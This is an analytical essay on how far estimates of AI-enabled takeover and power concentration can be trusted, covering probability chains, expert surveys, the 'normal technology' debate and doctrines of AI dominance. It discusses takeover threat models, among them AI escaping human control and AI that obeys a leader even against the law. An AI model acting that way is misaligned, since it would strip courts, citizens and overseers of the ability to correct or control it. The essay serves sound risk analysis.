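Suppose a takeover requires that machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, that one project gets far ahead, that its AI obeys the people in charge, that foreign rivals fail to stop it, and that courts and legislators at home fail too. If each of these five conditions has a 60 percent chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent.

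Supporters can reply that there are several ways to take over. Suppose a president, a company, a foreign autocracy and a government using emergency powers each have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. If these routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 percent. That leaves about a 19 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

Both calculations can be right, because each route has its own chain of conditions. If four independent routes each needed five conditions, and each condition had a 60 percent chance of being met, the chance that at least one route would succeed would be 28 percent. But the routes overlap, since nearly all of them need capable and obedient AI. If three of the five conditions were the same for every route, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

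The conditions may also be linked. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met if it is fast and a 30 percent chance if it is slow. Each condition still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are met is about 30 percent, compared with about 8 percent if they were independent.

Links between routes lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that society is fragile, and that each route has a 50 percent chance of working if it is and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 19 to 9 percent.

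| | Independent | Linked, as in the examples | Always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of all five conditions, at 60% each | 8% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one of four routes, at 5% each | 19% | 9% | 5% |

Assuming independence therefore favors critics when they multiply the probabilities of conditions, and supporters when they combine the probabilities of different routes. But some conditions make others less likely. A project that gets far ahead gives its rivals more reason to attack it, which could push the chance of all five conditions holding below 8 percent.

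Critics can also make a scenario look less likely by splitting one of its steps in two. If a step with a 60 percent chance is split into two independent, equally likely steps, each should be given about 77 percent, so that their combined chance is still 60 percent. Giving each of them 60 percent lowers the scenario's overall probability by two-fifths without any new evidence.

An average can also hide a large disagreement. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay about AI escaping human control, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe but warns that averages mislead when each step is very uncertain. In the example of fast and slow progress, the 30 percent is the average of 59 percent and almost zero. Finding out how fast AI will progress would be more useful than refining the average.

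### Models that rest on little data

Davidson's equation for national output has the same form as an equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, in which the growth rate rose as the population grew. The 1960 equation predicted that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the forecast did not account for people choosing to have fewer children as technology and living standards improve.

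Von Foerster had many centuries of population estimates, but AI researchers have much less data. Whitfill and Wu used the records of four companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, METR used data from 13 models to find the break in OpenAI's progress, and nobody has measured either number in the café model. None of these can reliably predict when an event will happen.

Models like the café model are mainly useful for showing what a claim depends on. The café model's condition for central ownership follows from its algebra, regardless of the data, but the assumption that real companies or whole countries behave like the cafés is speculative.

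More data on today's AI would not entirely solve the problem. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people are worried about. A count of coups carried out with AI so far would have the same flaw.

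### Probabilities that are guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of AI catastrophe have to use their judgement because they have no comparable events and no reliable theory. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the physics that connects them.

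Those judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

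Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions wouldn't show whose estimate to trust. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored by one common rule, to tell reliably which was better. This objection matters less for an estimate as high as nonplus's 23 percent, but nobody can check that figure until the century is over.

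*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as how long a task the best model will be able to complete, but a weaker one for forecasts about who will rule in 2100. Still, a government that refuses to use probabilities has to decide what to do, and ignoring the risk amounts to guessing that it is small.

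### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel placed "power centralization" among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm over the next five years. It estimated a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from this risk, even with pragmatic precautions.

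That figure is hard to take literally. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years on current trends. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. The experts may have expected several risks to occur together, used a low bar for catastrophe, or overestimated the probabilities. The study is better evidence that the experts rank concentrated power near the top than that its probability is 10 percent.

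The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed 350 experts in 2026. Its *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes them as foreign policy leaders with knowledge of fields such as AI, security, governance and law. Almost 70 percent expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

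A company could be the most powerful nonstate actor in the world and still obey a court order. The experts were more worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials meant to oversee them. That resembles the partnership between politicians and executives that nonplus considers one of the most likely routes.

Forecasts tied to a particular rate of AI progress would be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about the chance of the ten largest economies sliding into authoritarianism. Many of its questions required forecasters to consider specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing their answers across scenarios shows how much they think rapid progress would add to a risk that already exists.

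### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most influential sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products, and they expect AI's effects to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

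AI also learns slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could put more of them on the road only as fast as was safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who use AI will remain in control of it. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a plotter could not get the superhuman political advice that appears in Forethought's coup scenarios.

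Much of this position survives the rapid progress of 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years.

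Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which of these obstacles society could safely remove. Their position falls between those who think superintelligence will overcome the obstacles and those who want to protect existing institutions from change. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with answers a computer can check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

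A serious objection to any scenario that requires full automation within a few years is that hospitals, factories and ministries may not change how they work that quickly. A new mathematical proof or benchmark record doesn't answer this objection, because neither shows that these institutions have changed.

The argument that organisations will be slow to adopt AI is weaker against a seizure of power, which requires far fewer organisations to change, perhaps only the army units around the capital. A company can also use its own AI internally without waiting for customers to adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis.

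Slow adoption could even help one country pull ahead. If most countries took 30 years to reorganise around AI and one took five, the faster country could gain a large lead using models that anyone could buy.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The history of electricity partly supports that argument, since productivity in American factories grew much faster in the 1920s, after decades in which electricity had made little difference.

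### Is concentrated power a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends largely on events that haven't happened yet.

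Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label "speculative" to catastrophes caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals, but not to concentration of power. They list concentration of power with mass surveillance and authoritarianism among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. People and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests, as they have used earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are still extremely serious.

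A software intelligence explosion is speculative in the sense that research may yield too little progress to cause one. The uncertainty about a coup by a president with an automated army is more like the uncertainty about nuclear war, because it also depends on people's decisions. Better measurements could show whether the machines were capable of carrying out a coup, but not whether a future president would order one or whether Congress would already have prevented it.

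### An economist's view of the singleton

The economist Naudé concluded in 2022 that an intelligence explosion and existential risk from AI were "still science fiction", though worth studying. He argued that AI was confined to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where it is always possible to examine the consequences of an action before taking it. People live in a large world, where they sometimes have to act without doing so. An AI that could handle only small worlds would pose little threat of taking over the large one.

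That description fits the chatbots of 2022 better than the AI agents of 2026, which work for hours on jobs nobody has broken into steps for them. The rejected research papers suggest that the difference between small and large worlds still exists.

Naudé also considers what would happen if the limit did disappear. AGI could remove the coordination and information costs that stop companies from growing, so one corporation with robot workers might run the whole economy. Countries might reach a similar result by nationalising their resources and putting a single AI in charge.

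This argument covers only half of what determines a company's size. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. AI could make it cheaper to manage a huge company, but it could also make it cheaper for small ones to find suppliers, write contracts and check quality. One corporation would absorb the rest only if AI reduced the cost of management much more than the cost of trade.

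Naudé reports another objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that an obscure AI project could suddenly take over the world. Most innovation has been incremental and spread across many industries and places, so one project would have to outdo all of them at once. This is a strong objection to a takeover in a weekend by a small team, but a weaker one to a takeover by a large country that already has thousands of laboratories and factories.

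### What each side assumes

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion by its underlying assumptions into the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. They note that many experts hedge between them.

| Doctrine | AI progress | Who controls advanced AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Very fast once AI does AI research | The people who build it | The first to build superintelligence can defeat everyone else |
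| Extinction | Very fast | Nobody | AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity |
| Replacement | Usually slower | People | AI does much human work, but separate states and an economy survive |

The dominance doctrine comes closest to a singleton under human control. It requires rapid progress, obedient AI and weapons that can defeat any rival, so doubting any one of them is reason to reject it. Amadori and colleagues add that even a state that won the race might not remain stable at home.

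Extreme concentration of power also appears under the replacement doctrine, so rejecting the dominance doctrine doesn't remove the danger. AI could make its owners very rich, or free a government from depending on its citizens' taxes, without an intelligence explosion or a weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence. The danger is smaller in one respect, because the replacement doctrine assumes that other states remain independent.

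### Should governments wait for proof?

Several researchers who describe these scenarios, including Davidson and nonplus, admit that their conclusions are uncertain. This is a fair reply to a charge of overconfidence, but the evidence is still missing. Readers may also remember the 23 percent and forget the warnings around it.

Some of the mechanisms, such as the misuse of emergency powers and selective prosecution, need little new technology. They could entrench a ruler in one country, but they would not give anyone control of the world.

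Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. They answer that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much preparing for an alien invasion. But waiting for evidence is unusually dangerous when the threat is concentrated power, because the courts, voters and officials who would have to correct the mistake may no longer be able to.

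High stakes can't justify every precaution, however. Naudé illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises to return with $1 million if the victim hands over $10. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that he will keep his promise, the expected payment is $100, so a naive calculation favours handing over the money. The comparison would be apt if the risk of a takeover were one in a million, but not if it is several percent, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

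Some precautions could cause the problem they are meant to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that strict limits on who may have powerful AI would require licences and a permanent expansion of government power over research. They also think such limits would help for only a few months, because other countries can match the best models in that time. They want more justification for a measure if it takes effect before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

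Many safeguards against a takeover do fairly well by this standard. A rule that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup would take effect before any harm had appeared, but it restricts the government itself, and a legislature can pass it in the ordinary way. Merging all AI companies into one secret project by presidential order would do badly. The rule therefore needs much less evidence to justify it than the merger does.

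### What researchers can measure now

Researchers can already test parts of most of the assumptions, but usually not the part that would decide the outcome.

| Assumption | Measurable now | Not measurable yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Length of tasks that models complete, growth in research staff and computing power | Whether progress would keep accelerating after people stopped contributing |
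| Rivals fall behind | Months between comparable models, each country's computing capacity | How quickly rivals could copy advances during an intelligence explosion |
| Rulers stop needing people | Share of official work done by AI, number of autonomous weapons, sources of tax revenue | Whether human soldiers would stand aside for an automated force |
| AI obeys its leader, even against the law | How often models refuse harmful requests, results of audits | How a secret military model would behave in a constitutional crisis |
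| Central control becomes more efficient | Who makes decisions inside companies, how well AI learns from their records | Whether one planner could run a whole economy |
| A leader can disarm nuclear rivals | Results of missile defence tests, cost of sensors and interceptors | Whether an attack on every weapon at once would work |
| Crises increase central power permanently | Which emergency powers lapse and how governments reuse the rest | Whether a leader with an automated state would give them up |

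Outsiders can collect only some of the measurable figures. Tax revenue is public, and anyone can test a released model. Companies decide who may examine their unreleased models and how much of the evidence to publish, and armed forces reveal even less.
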